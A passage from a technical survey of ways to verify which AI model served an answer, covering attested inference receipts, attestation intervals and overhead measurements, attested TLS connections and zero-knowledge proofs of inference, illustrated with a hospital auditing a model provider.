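The usual alternative to attesting every reply is an attested signing key. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) specifies one in detail, along with a format for the records it signs. AIR is an individual proposal from Tsyrulnikov, at the company Cyntrisec, not an IETF standard. The IETF's index lists version 02, dated 5 July 2026, as work in progress.

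The software in the TEE generates the key pair and requests an attestation. Hardware attestations have a field that the software can fill with any data, and the hardware signs this field together with the hashes of the software. On AWS Nitro, the software puts the public key there. On Intel's TDX, the field holds only 64 bytes, so the software fills it with a hash of several items, including the public key, the verifier's nonce and the key for the encrypted connection. The verifier recomputes this hash from the items and compares it with the field. The verifier can then attribute every signature by that key to the measured software, as long as the private key stays in the TEE and the software signs only what it has processed.

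AIR also forbids using the key for anything except receipts. Otherwise an attacker might obtain a signature made for another purpose and present it as a receipt.

In a separate format for AI receipts, which the IETF (2026) published as a draft in August, the verifier must get the public key from a source other than the receipt. A key inside the receipt shows only that nobody has altered the record. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a false receipt and enclose the public key.

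Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in the server and copies the private key. Tsyrulnikov describes how the attacker could then obtain a genuine attestation for some other program, sign receipts with the stolen key and cite the new attestation in them. A verifier that checks the signature and the hash of the attestation will accept these receipts unless it also checks that the attestation contains the key.

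This check fails if the attacker cites the original attestation, because the stolen key does belong to it. Receipts signed on an unattested server would then look like genuine ones until verifiers stopped accepting the key. The provider could limit the damage by generating and attesting a new key at regular intervals, such as every day, but it would have to choose that interval too. Tsyrulnikov suggests changing keys to protect privacy, since an observer can link all the receipts signed with the same key.

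### What a receipt contains

An AIR receipt covers one request and one response, and is usually smaller than a kilobyte. It has 16 required fields and two optional ones, all covered by one signature. The signature proves that the contents came from the server, but not that they are true. Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields by how an outsider can check them.

| Field | How a recipient can check it |
|---|---|
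| Hash of the model | Compare it with the hash in the audit |
| Hashes of the request and the response | Recompute them from the text sent and received |
| Nonce (optional) | Only the party that sent it can check it |
| Hash of the attestation | Obtain the attestation and hash it |
| Hardware measurements | Compare them with the verified attestation |
| Issuer, model name, model version, policy version | No independent check |
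| Time, duration, peak memory | No independent check |
| Receipt identifier, sequence number | No independent check |
| Security mode ("production" or "evaluation") | No independent check |

An outsider can check some of the fields, but these checks don't prove that the audited model produced the response. If the model hash matches the audit, the server has named the right model, but a dishonest server could name that model and run another. The hashes of the request and response identify the two texts but don't prove that the model produced the response from the request. On both points, the hospital relies on the server's software, which it trusts because the attestation contains that software's hash and someone has examined the code.

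The only use of the security mode is to let an honest server mark a test receipt as "evaluation", which verifiers must then reject for production use. The value "production" offers no reassurance, because a dishonest server would write it too. An earlier IETF format for attestation data had a field in which a device declared its own security level, but the working group removed it because such a declaration doesn't prove that the device is secure.

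### Checking a receipt

The verifier first checks the receipt's format and signature. Only then does it read the fields, confirm that all the required ones are present and apply its own rules, such as the expected model hash or a maximum age. A receipt that passes is a genuine record signed by whoever holds the key. To conclude that the record came from an attested TEE, the verifier has more to do:

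1. Obtain the attestation that matches the hash in the receipt, and verify it against the manufacturer's certificates.
2. Check that this attestation contains the key that signed the receipt.
3. Compare every measurement in the receipt with the attestation, byte by byte.
4. Reject the receipt if it omits a measurement that the verifier needs.
5. Compare the measurements with the expected values, and reject machines that run in debugging mode or have outdated firmware.
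6. Check the nonce, or reject any receipt whose identifier has appeared before.

The rule about omitted measurements matters most on Intel's TDX. An AIR receipt from a TDX machine must include the registers for the platform, but the server can omit those that identify the application. If it does, all the remaining values can match even though the wrong model server is running.

Tsyrulnikov requires verifiers to report whether they did the full check or only the basic one, and Cyntrisec's reference software does the full check only on AWS Nitro. On TDX and Google's Confidential Space, receipts refer to an attestation made at boot, while a separate attestation contains the signing key. AIR requires a single document for both, so it treats these receipts as signed logs without proof of a TEE. *Attestable Audits* also used Nitro and had to run its model on a CPU there. Cyntrisec ran its test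 on a machine with an NVIDIA GPU on Google's platform, so the company has yet to show the complete chain for a model on a GPU. The draft lists no implementations from outside the company.

### A valid receipt on an old attestation

A receipt can pass the full check even when it relies on an old attestation. According to Tsyrulnikov, the attestation is "typically captured at workload start, not per inference". In the hospital's case, the server attests its key at start-up on Monday and signs a receipt for Thursday's answer with the same key. The receipt shows that a key belonging to the software measured on Monday signed a record of this answer, but not that the inference ran when the server made the attestation.

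It doesn't prove that the inference ran on Thursday at 2:20 either, since that time comes from the server's clock, which the provider may control. A compromised server could also sign receipts in advance and hand them out later.

If the hospital's software sends a random number, called a nonce, with the question and gets it back in the receipt ten seconds later, the server must have signed the receipt within those ten seconds. If the measured software works as intended, it also ran the model in that time. But the measurement of that software is still 80 hours old. Without a nonce, the hospital can only set a maximum age for receipts, and Tsyrulnikov describes the result as recentness rather than freshness.

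Suppose a patient comes to harm and an auditor examines the receipt in December. The auditor didn't send the nonce and can't tell when the hospital did. A compromised server could have invented the nonce along with the rest of the record. The auditor would have to rely on the hospital's own list of nonces, and the hospital may be a party to the dispute.

The auditor could use outside evidence to narrow down when the server signed the receipt. A timestamp from an independent log would give the latest possible signing time, and an epoch identifier included in the receipt and broadcast at a known time would give the earliest. Tsyrulnikov mentions both methods, but version 1 of AIR defines neither.

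### The hash identifies a file

The model hash identifies the provider's stored model files, but the server may change the model after reading them. It may quantise the weights, storing them with less precision to save memory, or merge several GPU operations into one, which can alter the rounding. It may also use a small model to propose the next words and the large model to check them. Tsyrulnikov points out that such methods can make the running model differ numerically from the one in the files without changing the hash.

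A provider could thus have the 16-bit model audited, then run a server that reduces the weights to four bits as it loads them. Every receipt would still show the audited hash, even though the answers came from the kind of compressed model that scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU in *Attestable Audits*. The hospital could detect this only through the server's software, and only if the measurement includes the relevant settings and someone has read the code.

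Version 1 has no fields for sampling settings such as temperature, but Tsyrulnikov lists them as candidates for a later version. With such fields, the hospital could reject receipts with the wrong temperature, but it couldn't confirm that the server had used the temperature on the receipt. Rerunning the question wouldn't confirm this either, because inference on GPUs doesn't give bit-for-bit identical results each time.

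Hidden system prompts pose a similar difficulty. AIR lets the server's software define what counts as the request. The hospital can recompute the request hash if it covers only the doctor's question, but then learns nothing about the system prompt. If the hash also covers the provider's secret system prompt, the hospital can't recompute it. A later version of AIR might hash the question, the system prompt and any retrieved documents separately, which would at least show the hospital when one of them had changed.

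AIR also leaves out the GPU, because each receipt refers only to the CPU's attestation document. A receipt from a server with an NVIDIA H100 therefore looks the same whether or not the GPU is protecting its memory. If the memory is unprotected, the provider might alter the weights on the GPU after the CPU has hashed them. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting a receipt as evidence about the GPU and expects verifiers to check the GPU separately. Other IETF drafts deal with combining evidence from several chips. Until they are finished, the measured software could check the GPU's evidence at start-up and refuse to load the model if the check fails. The hospital would again be relying on software that someone has examined.

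### Attesting again on an open connection

The hospital can limit the age of the evidence by asking for a new attestation while its connection to the provider stays open. Such a connection normally uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group has an approved charter for adding attestation to TLS. An early draft of the charter calls for fresh evidence on each connection and forbids changes to TLS's existing messages. The group has adopted *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), which describes what the work should achieve, but the protocols below are still proposals from individuals.

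The main dispute is over when the server should sign its evidence. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) compares the options. Evidence signed before the handshake can be of any age if the server's clock is untrustworthy. Evidence signed during the handshake describes the server only as the connection opens, so it may not cover things the server loads later, such as the weights. After the handshake, the hospital can ask for evidence as often as it likes, and Sardar concludes that long connections need this even if the server also signed evidence earlier.

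Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, describe a way to do it. The hospital sends a request containing a new random value, which they call the context. The server then calculates

binding value = Hash(public key ∥ TLS-Exporter("Attestation", context, 32))

The exporter is a TLS function that derives 32 bytes from the secrets of the current connection. The public key comes from the server's certificate, and the matching private key must never leave the TEE. The server puts the binding value into its evidence, and the hospital calculates the value itself and compares the two. If an attacker relays evidence from a different connection, the values differ because the connection secrets differ. To request another attestation, the hospital sends a new context, which takes one round trip, whereas closing the connection and opening another would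 take one and a half.

Sardar and colleagues require the first attestation to succeed before the two sides exchange any data. They also prohibit TLS's shortcut for resuming an earlier session, because a resumed session could carry data before the attestation is complete. They set no interval for later attestations, so the hospital has to choose one using the arithmetic in the previous section.

The draft by Sheffer and others (2026) puts the evidence into the handshake instead. Supporters argue that this saves a round trip, but an engineer whom Sardar quotes doubts that the saving matters. In his informal test on a local network, setting up a connection and producing the evidence took 1,020 milliseconds on Intel's TDX and 140 on AMD's SEV-SNP, far longer than a message needs to cross such a network. A co-chair of the working group replied that whether the saving matters depends on the distance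 between the two sides, and that a delay in the middle of a session can disrupt streaming more than one at the start.

Sardar also reports that all the prominent implementations of attestation during the handshake are vulnerable to relay attacks. However, Sardar co-authored the competing protocol, and its formal analysis is still unfinished.

An attested connection cannot replace receipts, because it provides evidence only to the hospital. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys, so the hospital could have forged its record of the conversation, and an auditor would have no reason to believe it. The hospital cannot forge a receipt, because the signing key is in the provider's TEE.

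The hospital could combine the two by asking the server to attest its signing key again every hour and having each later receipt refer to the newest attestation. Each receipt would then rely on evidence signed no more than an hour earlier, although the hashes in that evidence might still date from start-up. AIR permits this if each new attestation contains both the key and the measurements.

### Outputs without a receipt

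A set of valid receipts doesn't show that every output has one. A provider's attested server could issue 100,000 valid receipts in a day while another server answers other questions with a cheaper model and issues none. A customer that requires a receipt with every answer would notice a missing one at once. But an auditor who wants to know how the provider treats all its customers sees only the 100,000 receipts, and can't tell from them that the other answers exist.

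AIR's sequence numbers help only a little. The number should rise by one with each receipt and resets when the server restarts. A gap suggests that someone has withheld a receipt, but an unbroken series proves nothing about the cheaper server, whose outputs were never numbered. A compromised server can also write any number. AIR covers only successful inferences, so a separate draft covers recording refusals.

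Tsyrulnikov gives the most space to one remedy, a transparency log, which is an append-only public record run by someone other than the provider. The log returns a short proof that it contains a given receipt, with an independent time and position. It can't detect unsubmitted receipts, so Tsyrulnikov says a service would need further rules. These could require the provider to submit every receipt, or to sign a list of all the receipts in each session. The hospital's software could also refuse to display an answer until it has proof that the log contains the answer's receipt. That rule would ensure that the log has a receipt for every answer the hospital's software displays, but it wouldn't help customers whose software doesn't check.

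Publishing receipts can also reveal private answers. A hash hides a long text well enough, but if the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", anyone can hash both and see which one matches. The server can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the answer before hashing it. The hospital and any auditor then need that value to check the hospital's receipts.

Compute accounting compares the total work done by the AI chips with the work that the receipts account for. Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a monitoring processor next to each chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. An auditor could make the comparison if that processor metered the chip's total work. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so an eight-billion-parameter model needs about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations to produce 100,000 answers of 200 tokens each, not counting the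 work of reading the questions. If the chips performed 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a fifth of the work would have no receipt.

AIR receipts contain no token counts, so the auditor would need either the answers or an extra field in the receipts for those counts. The comparison would also have to be precise. A model with one billion parameters needs an eighth of the computation per token, so the unexplained fifth would be enough to produce 200,000 answers from that smaller model, twice as many as the receipts cover. Work on a chip without a monitor would not appear in the total.

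## Measurements: the cost of hardware attestation at each inference

If the hospital got a new attestation with every answer, and the server hashed its weights each time, the attestation gap would shrink to the seconds in which the model ran. The usual objection is the added time, because the processor has to sign the evidence and the server has to hash whatever the evidence is meant to cover. Signing takes longer than hashing for tiny models, but hashing takes far longer for a large language model.

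### Six small models on Intel SGX

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, timed the two parts separately. They used SGX, an Intel TEE that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. For each inference, their program reads the model and the input from disk, runs the model, and gets a hardware signature over three hashes:

Sign(h(M), h(I), h(O))

Here M is the model, I the input and O the output. The program hashes each file while copying it into protected memory and then works from that copy, so nobody can swap the file between the hash and the inference.

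The researchers trained a small and a large model for each of three tasks: predicting income from census records, judging age from photos of faces, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The models had between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters, and all ran on a CPU. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Each time below is an average over 100 single inferences, in milliseconds, and the percentages are recalculated from these averages.

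| Model | Size | Inference alone | Hashing | Hardware attestation | Added by hashing and attesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, small | 0.05 MB | 0.75 | 0.70 | 28.97 | 3,956% |
| Census, large | 1.2 MB | 7.87 | 2.78 | 26.26 | 369% |
| Faces, small | 37 MB | 229.39 | 63.48 | 27.38 | 40% |
| Faces, large | 59 MB | 352.29 | 97.26 | 29.26 | 36% |
| Reviews, small | 3.7 MB | 54.17 | 6.41 | 23.13 | 55% |
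| Reviews, large | 7.6 MB | 101.05 | 12.57 | 31.78 | 44% |

The hardware attestation takes 23 to 32 milliseconds regardless of the model, because the processor signs only a few short hashes. Duddu and colleagues measured a similar duration when they attested whole training runs, where it added at most 0.32%. The percentage for the small census model is enormous mostly because that model requires so little computation.

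Duddu and colleagues give the range as 39% to 3,955%. For two of the percentages in their table, they mistakenly divide the large model's added time by the small model's inference time. The table lists 55% for the large face model and 82% for the large review model, but the times in the same table work out to 36% and 44%.

The lower percentages also understate the overhead of per-inference attestation on a busy server, which would keep the model in memory. The small face model's 229 milliseconds include 222 for reading the model from disk and only 6 for computing the answer. Without the loading, an inference takes 7.4 milliseconds, including storing the result, and the hardware attestation alone adds about 370%.

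### Batching and an attested key

One of the two remedies Duddu and colleagues suggest is to collect several inputs from the same client and attest them together. In one of their accuracy tests, a single attestation covered 11,853 photos, and hashing and attesting added 1.18 seconds to a job of more than 11 minutes. That is 0.1 milliseconds per photo, compared with 91 milliseconds for attesting a single photo with the same model.

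With batching, the evidence arrives only when the batch is complete. That would suit a hospital that runs scans through a model overnight and reads the results in the morning, but not a doctor waiting for an answer about two drugs.

The other remedy is to sign each answer with an attested key, which ties the answer to an earlier measurement rather than a new one. Signing a result in software took 0.18 to 4.84 milliseconds, compared with 23 to 32 milliseconds for hardware attestation.

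The paper's table understates the overhead that remains with this remedy. It lists 0.17% to 1.17%, but these figures are ratios mislabeled as percentages, so the actual range is 17% to 117%. For the small census model, hashing and signing add 0.88 milliseconds to an inference of 0.75 milliseconds, an overhead of 117%.

| Model | Added by hashing and signing | Printed overhead | Overhead from the same milliseconds |
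|---|---|---|---|
| Census, small | 0.88 ms | 1.17% | 117% |
| Census, large | 6.56 ms | 0.83% | 83% |
| Faces, small | 67.87 ms | 0.30% | 30% |
| Faces, large | 102.10 ms | 0.29% | 29% |
| Reviews, small | 11.05 ms | 0.20% | 20% |
| Reviews, large | 17.13 ms | 0.17% | 17% |

After the correction, signing still adds less overhead than attesting. But a provider that read the printed figures would expect signing to remove almost all the overhead, and for the face models it falls only from 40% to 30% and from 36% to 29%. Most of the remaining overhead comes from hashing. For the small face model, hashing the model and the photo again takes 63 of the 68 milliseconds added.

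### Hashing the weights again

Hashing the small face model and its input, about 37 MB in total, took 63 milliseconds. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 GB. At the same rate, hashing it would take about four minutes for every answer. This figure is calculated, not measured, and assumes that one processor core does all the work. A server could split the file into pieces, hash them on many cores and then hash the list of results. With 32 cores and perfect scaling, that would take seven or eight seconds, which is still longer than many answers take to generate.

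Chantasantitam and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in a confidential virtual machine on Intel's TDX with an NVIDIA H100 to measure how long attesting a single answer takes. The run took 43.3 seconds, compared with 14.5 seconds in the same machine without hashing or attestation. Hashing the 15 GB model accounted for 27.2 seconds of the difference, and producing the evidence from the CPU and GPU accounted for 0.75 seconds.

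That is 0.55 GB per second, close to the 0.59 GB per second in the SGX experiments. The two groups share several members and used the same type of Intel processor, so the agreement is weak evidence about other machines. But it suggests that the four-minute estimate is about right for unparallelised hashing on that processor.

The two papers calculate overhead differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Chantasantitam and colleagues report the overhead for the single answer as 66% of the total time. Relative to the time without attestation, the measure used in the SGX tables, it is 198%. By that measure, the overhead was 84% for Gemma 3 4B and 123% for Phi-4-Mini, which are about half the size of the Llama model.

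They consider a proof for one isolated answer unusual and also tested a conversation of 50 questions. The server hashed the model only once, in about 28 seconds. The conversation took 256 seconds with attestation and 227 without, so the overhead fell to 13%. The attestation includes a hash of the earlier questions and answers, so one attestation can cover the whole conversation. But if it comes only at the end, a doctor who acts on the first answer does so before receiving it.

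Even a new attestation for every answer wouldn't stop a provider from running the question several times and passing on the answer it liked best, because each run produces valid evidence. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish nonces that expire, or accept only proofs that cover whole sessions and so show the history of responses. Expiring nonces limit retries less when runs are faster. At 43 seconds a run, one machine can complete only one attempt before a one-minute nonce expires. In the 50-question session, answers took about 4.5 seconds each, so one machine could make about 13 attempts in that minute, and a provider with more machines could make more.

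### Hash at loading, then rely on isolation

For large models, the practical choice is to hash the weights once, as the server loads them into protected memory, and then rely on the TEE's isolation. This removes the four-minute delay from every answer but brings back the attestation gap, so the hospital again has to rely on Monday's hash for Thursday's answer.

Hashing the weights again would also be harder on a GPU server than the arithmetic implies. The weights in use are in the GPU's memory, so hashing the file on disk, or a copy in the CPU's memory, wouldn't show whether they had changed. The server would have to copy the weights back from the GPU or compute the hash there.

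Verifying model files as they load seems to add little time. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) compares a server that checks the files' bytes during loading with one that opens the files without checking them. Over 12 boots, start-up took 1.08 times as long with the check, but the 95% interval runs from 0.90 to 1.30, so the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Loading took a median of 6.2 seconds with the check and 5.6 without.

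Once loaded, the service took 0.94% longer per request than running the model directly. Most of the extra time came from communication and scheduling. The time inside the service was the same within the margin of error.

The TEE adds its own overhead, separate from that of attesting. On CPUs, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) finds overheads of 4.8% to 6.2% for SGX and 5.5% to 10.7% for TDX. For an H100 under TDX, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21% longer for Mistral-7B and 27% to 30% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This overhead is present whether a provider attests once a month or with every answer, so it affects the decision to use a TEE but not how often to attest.

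### Services that call a model elsewhere

Attesting every answer seems to add much less time when the TEE contains no model. Jin and colleagues attest a safety filter and send the questions to an outside model. On Amazon's Nitro, generating an attestation took 97.8 milliseconds and verifying it took 5.1 milliseconds. Generating a response took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds, so the attestation added about 4% to that time.

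Running in the TEE added more overhead than the attestation did. Responses took 25% to 38% longer than they did outside the TEE, which Jin and colleagues attribute to encryption and to the network proxies that a Nitro enclave needs. The machine also cost 18.5 times as much, at 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, because the enclave has to keep its whole operating system and all its software in memory.

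In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users could ask the agent for an attestation. If one user in a hundred asked, the work of generating attestations would fall to a hundredth, but the other 99 would have no evidence for their own answers.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* attests a gateway, a program that passes questions on to models run by other companies. On Nitro, in 95% of cases, verifying the attestation took at most 4.8 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took at most 4.0 milliseconds. Each step happens once per session. In 30 live requests to an outside model, the median time to a complete answer was about 3.3 seconds.

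The figure of nearly 5 milliseconds covers only the client's check, not the time taken to produce the evidence. If producing it takes about as long as in Jin and colleagues' system, which also uses Nitro, a session would start with roughly 107 milliseconds of attestation work and set-up, or about 11 milliseconds per question over ten questions.

At the 95th percentile, signing the record of each exchange took 0.107 milliseconds and checking the signature took 0.143. The researchers measured both on an Apple desktop processor outside any TEE, where the whole protected path added 0.44 milliseconds to a request. The protected path's peak throughput was 10,650 requests a second, 79% of the unprotected gateway's 13,500.

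Based on these figures, it is practical for a provider to sign or even attest every answer. But neither system hashes any weights, so the hospital would still have to trust the outside company's claim about which model it is running.

### Proof of execution on a microcontroller

Hardware on a very small device can also prove that it has run a model on an input. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a development board with a Cortex-M33, a cheap processor of the kind found in sensors. Its method, proof of execution, adds to ordinary attestation by proving that a particular function ran from beginning to end without interruption and produced the reported output.

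Before the first inference, the protected part of the board hashes the program and the public part of the model and compares the result with a stored value. It then locks the memory so that other software can't change it. To run the model, it disables interrupts, opens the memory to the inference program, and locks everything again when the program finishes. Here too, the device hashes the model once and relies on isolation afterwards, although the model is only 76 KB.

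An inference took 1,160.93 milliseconds without the protection and 1,161.76 with it. The paper's headline overhead is the difference, 0.83 milliseconds or 0.07%. This figure excludes another 230 milliseconds for signing each proof, about 20% of the inference time. Kiri and colleagues exclude signing because the system they compare theirs with would also have to sign its results. That makes sense when comparing two secure designs, but if a manufacturer's device currently signs nothing, adding proofs would make each inference take about 20% longer.

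Preparing the memory takes 77 milliseconds, and registering a user's permission takes 457. Kiri and colleagues expect the preparation to happen once per session rather than at each inference.

### Latency and throughput

Adding a 30-millisecond attestation to a 3.3-second answer lengthens it by about 1%, which a doctor wouldn't notice. But a service that gives 50 answers a second would need 1.5 seconds of attestation work every second. If the processor handled one attestation at a time, the queue would keep growing. At that rate, a single hourly attestation would cover 180,000 answers, adding about 0.17 microseconds per answer.

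Attestation takes longer on servers with GPUs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds to produce the evidence for a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200, about 40 times as long as on SGX. The GPU may not be the main reason, since an attested connection to a TDX machine also took about a second to set up in the informal test mentioned earlier.

The following table applies each measured time to a service that gives 50 answers a second and takes 3.3 seconds to produce each one. None of the rows includes the time to hash the weights.

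| Work for each answer | Time | Share of a 3.3-second answer | Work per second at 50 answers a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation on SGX (Duddu and colleagues) | about 30 ms | 0.9% | 1.5 s |
| Attestation on Nitro (Jin and colleagues) | 97.8 ms | 3% | 4.9 s |
| Attestation on TDX and H100 (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 0.75 s | 23% | 37.5 s |
| Attestation on TDX and H200 (*EnclaveX*) | 1.16 s | 35% | 58 s |
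| Software signature on SGX (Duddu and colleagues) | up to 4.84 ms | 0.15% | 0.24 s |
| Software signature outside a TEE (*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance*) | 0.107 ms | 0.003% | 0.005 s |

Large services spread their traffic over many machines, and each machine can produce its own attestations. If 100 servers share the 50 answers a second, each has two seconds per attestation, which is enough even if an attestation takes 1.16 seconds. Machines may also be able to produce several attestations at once. The timings above are for attestations made one at a time, so they don't show how quickly the hardware would produce them under load.

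Signing each answer in software with an attested key avoids the problem. Even the slowest software signature in the table would use about a quarter of one processor core at 50 answers a second. The provider could then attest the key and hash the weights on a schedule, but it would still have to decide how often.

### A simple model of the interval

None of these papers derives an attestation interval from the overhead it reports, so the mathematical model below is the author's own. It weighs the overhead of attesting against the harm done by answers from the wrong AI model.

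Suppose a provider attests every T hours and each attestation costs c. It then spends c/T an hour. Suppose also that lasting changes to the model happen by accident r times an hour, that the service gives λ answers an hour, and that each answer from a changed model does an amount of harm h. On average, a change affects λT/2 answers before the next check, as calculated earlier. The total cost per hour is

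c/T + r·h·λ·T/2

Attesting less often makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + r·h·λ/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(r·h·λ))

Suppose a service gives 50 answers a second, or 180,000 an hour. Hashing the weights and attesting them costs five cents, a change puts the wrong model in service until the next check once every 30 days, and each wrong-model answer does one cent of harm on average. These last three figures are invented. Checking every 12 minutes then gives the lowest total of attestation spending and expected harm, at 25 cents an hour each. With hourly checks, the total would rise from 50 cents to $1.30 an hour. Hashing and attesting for every answer at the same price would cost the provider $9,000 an hour.

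Because of the square root, the best interval isn't very sensitive to bad guesses. If the harm per answer, h, is four times as high as estimated, the best interval halves, to six minutes. This helps because h is by far the hardest number to estimate, since most answers from a slightly different model do no harm, but one about a drug interaction might kill someone.

The cost c has to include hashing the weights in use. If the provider only signs an earlier hash again, c drops to a fraction of a cent and the formula gives an interval of a few seconds. But those attestations wouldn't detect a change in the weights, so the harm would continue. Hashing time also sets a minimum interval. If hashing takes four minutes, a server with one hashing process can't check every two minutes.

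The formula does not hold for a provider that times its changes to the schedule. It assumes that changes occur at a fixed rate r, as hardware faults do, and that each one begins at a random moment and lasts until the next check. A dishonest provider that knows T can install the cheaper model just after each check and restore the audited one just before the next, so that every attestation passes. With a 12-minute interval and two minutes for each swap, the cheaper model runs for eight minutes out of every 12. It gives 120,000 answers an hour, and at one cent of harm per answer, the harm is $1,200 an hour rather than 25 cents.

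Shortening the interval does little against such a provider until the interval nears four minutes, the time the two swaps take together. A provider that keeps both models in memory could switch between them much faster than the server can hash the weights.

Checks at random times would make the switching risky. They would also double the average wait between a change and the next check, so the best average interval for accidental changes in the example would fall from 12 minutes to about eight and a half. The formula still couldn't give the right interval for a dishonest provider, because r would depend on how much the provider saves by using the cheaper model and what it loses if the hospital catches it.

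## Measurements: cryptographic proofs and sampled checks of outputs

The methods described so far give the hospital direct evidence only about the machine, not about its answers. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that the audited weights, applied to the doctor's question, produce the given answer. The hospital can check the proof without trusting the provider's hardware or the chip manufacturer's keys. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

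### How a proof ties an answer to the weights

The provider first commits to the weights. This commitment fixes the weights and lets the provider later prove particular facts about them without disclosing the rest. In the spring, the auditor confirms that the commitment matches the model it tested, then publishes the commitment.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the steps a provider takes at each inference. The provider writes the model's calculation as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Matrix multiplications become many small multiplications and additions. Functions awkward to express this way, such as softmax, become lookups in a table of permitted input-output pairs. The provider runs the model, records every intermediate value and also commits to those values. It must then prove that they satisfy all the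 equations.

If the hospital checked the equations one by one, it would repeat the whole inference. The sumcheck protocol avoids this. Each entry in the product of two matrices A and B is a sum:

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik · B_kj

With 4,096 (2¹²) terms, the protocol takes 12 rounds. In each round, the provider sends a short polynomial that should summarise the remaining terms, the verifier replies with a random number, and the number of terms halves. A provider that starts from a false sum has to send a false polynomial in some round. A false polynomial of degree two agrees with the true one at two points at most, so in a field with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, the verifier's random number will almost certainly expose it. At the end, the verifier needs only one weighted combination of the entries of A and one of B, and the provider proves both against its commitments. In practice, the random numbers come from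 hashing the messages so far, so the provider can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

Such a proof leaves no attestation gap for the answer it covers, because it applies to the calculation that produced the answer, not to the state of a server at some earlier time. If altering the weights on Wednesday changed Thursday's answer, the provider could not prove that answer against the spring commitment. A proof produced a week after an answer would cover it just as well.

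Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for commercial model services, describes the guarantee as possession of a valid record of the computation, so the proof doesn't establish which machine wrote the answer. The provider could write the answer with a cheaper model and then prove that the audited model gives the same text, which would do the hospital no harm. But the provider could do harm by rerunning the question and keeping the answer it prefers, as it could with per-inference attestation. The proof therefore has to cover the random numbers used to pick each word. Song's design commits the provider to a sampling key but still lets it try several values of its own nonce.

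Most provers also need a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the floating-point model that a service normally runs on GPUs. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) compared the two versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The two versions chose the same next token at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a test text. If the disagreements were independent, a 20-token answer from the floating-point model would match the provable one only about 4% of the time. The provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor would have to test that version rather than the original, because conversion can introduce serious errors. In an early attempt by Lim and Yong, using too few bits in one part of the model turned its output into nonsense.

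### Prover times

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes far longer than the inference. The table converts reported times to seconds per token. Xia and colleagues, who collected most of the figures, warn against comparing them directly because hardware, security levels, number formats and text lengths differ.

| Prover | Model | Tokens in the sequence | Hardware | Seconds per token |
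|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 0.39 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32 (inferred) | CPU server | 0.68 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 | CPU server | 0.30 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Whole generated sequence | CPU servers | 0.34 to 0.47 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | Whole generated sequence | CPU servers | 0.69 to 0.94 |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3 8B | Not stated | One CPU thread | 150 |
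| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 16K | One H100 GPU | 0.019 |

Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, don't state the number of tokens, so Xia and colleagues inferred 32 from the size of the matrices.

Per-token proving times are a poor guide to short answers, because much of the work depends on the size of the model rather than the length of the text. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), DeepProve's software took 104 seconds to produce a proof for GPT-2 with 16 tokens and 32 CPU threads. That is 6.5 seconds per token, many times slower than the developers' peak figures. Increasing the length from 4 tokens to 32 raised the proving time only about 1.8-fold.

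Other estimates of proving time are too high. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checks that need less computation, repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. The calculation multiplies zkLLM's 803 seconds by 2,000, but those 803 seconds already cover a pass over 2,048 tokens. Once the answer exists, the prover can run the question and answer through the model together and check that each token follows from the ones before it. With this shortcut, which zkPyTorch's developers describe, proving the whole answer would take minutes.

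Other groups have rerun zkLLM. Xia and colleagues measured about 25.5 minutes for 2,048 tokens, compared with the developers' figure of about 13 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports 388.3 seconds for the smaller Llama 2 7B on an RTX 3090. The developers' figure is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two.

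Newer provers are much faster. *Sable* (2026) divides proving time by model size and number of tokens. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve does hide them, and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token. According to Song, that is still 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same text as input.

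### 150 seconds a token and 53 tokens a second

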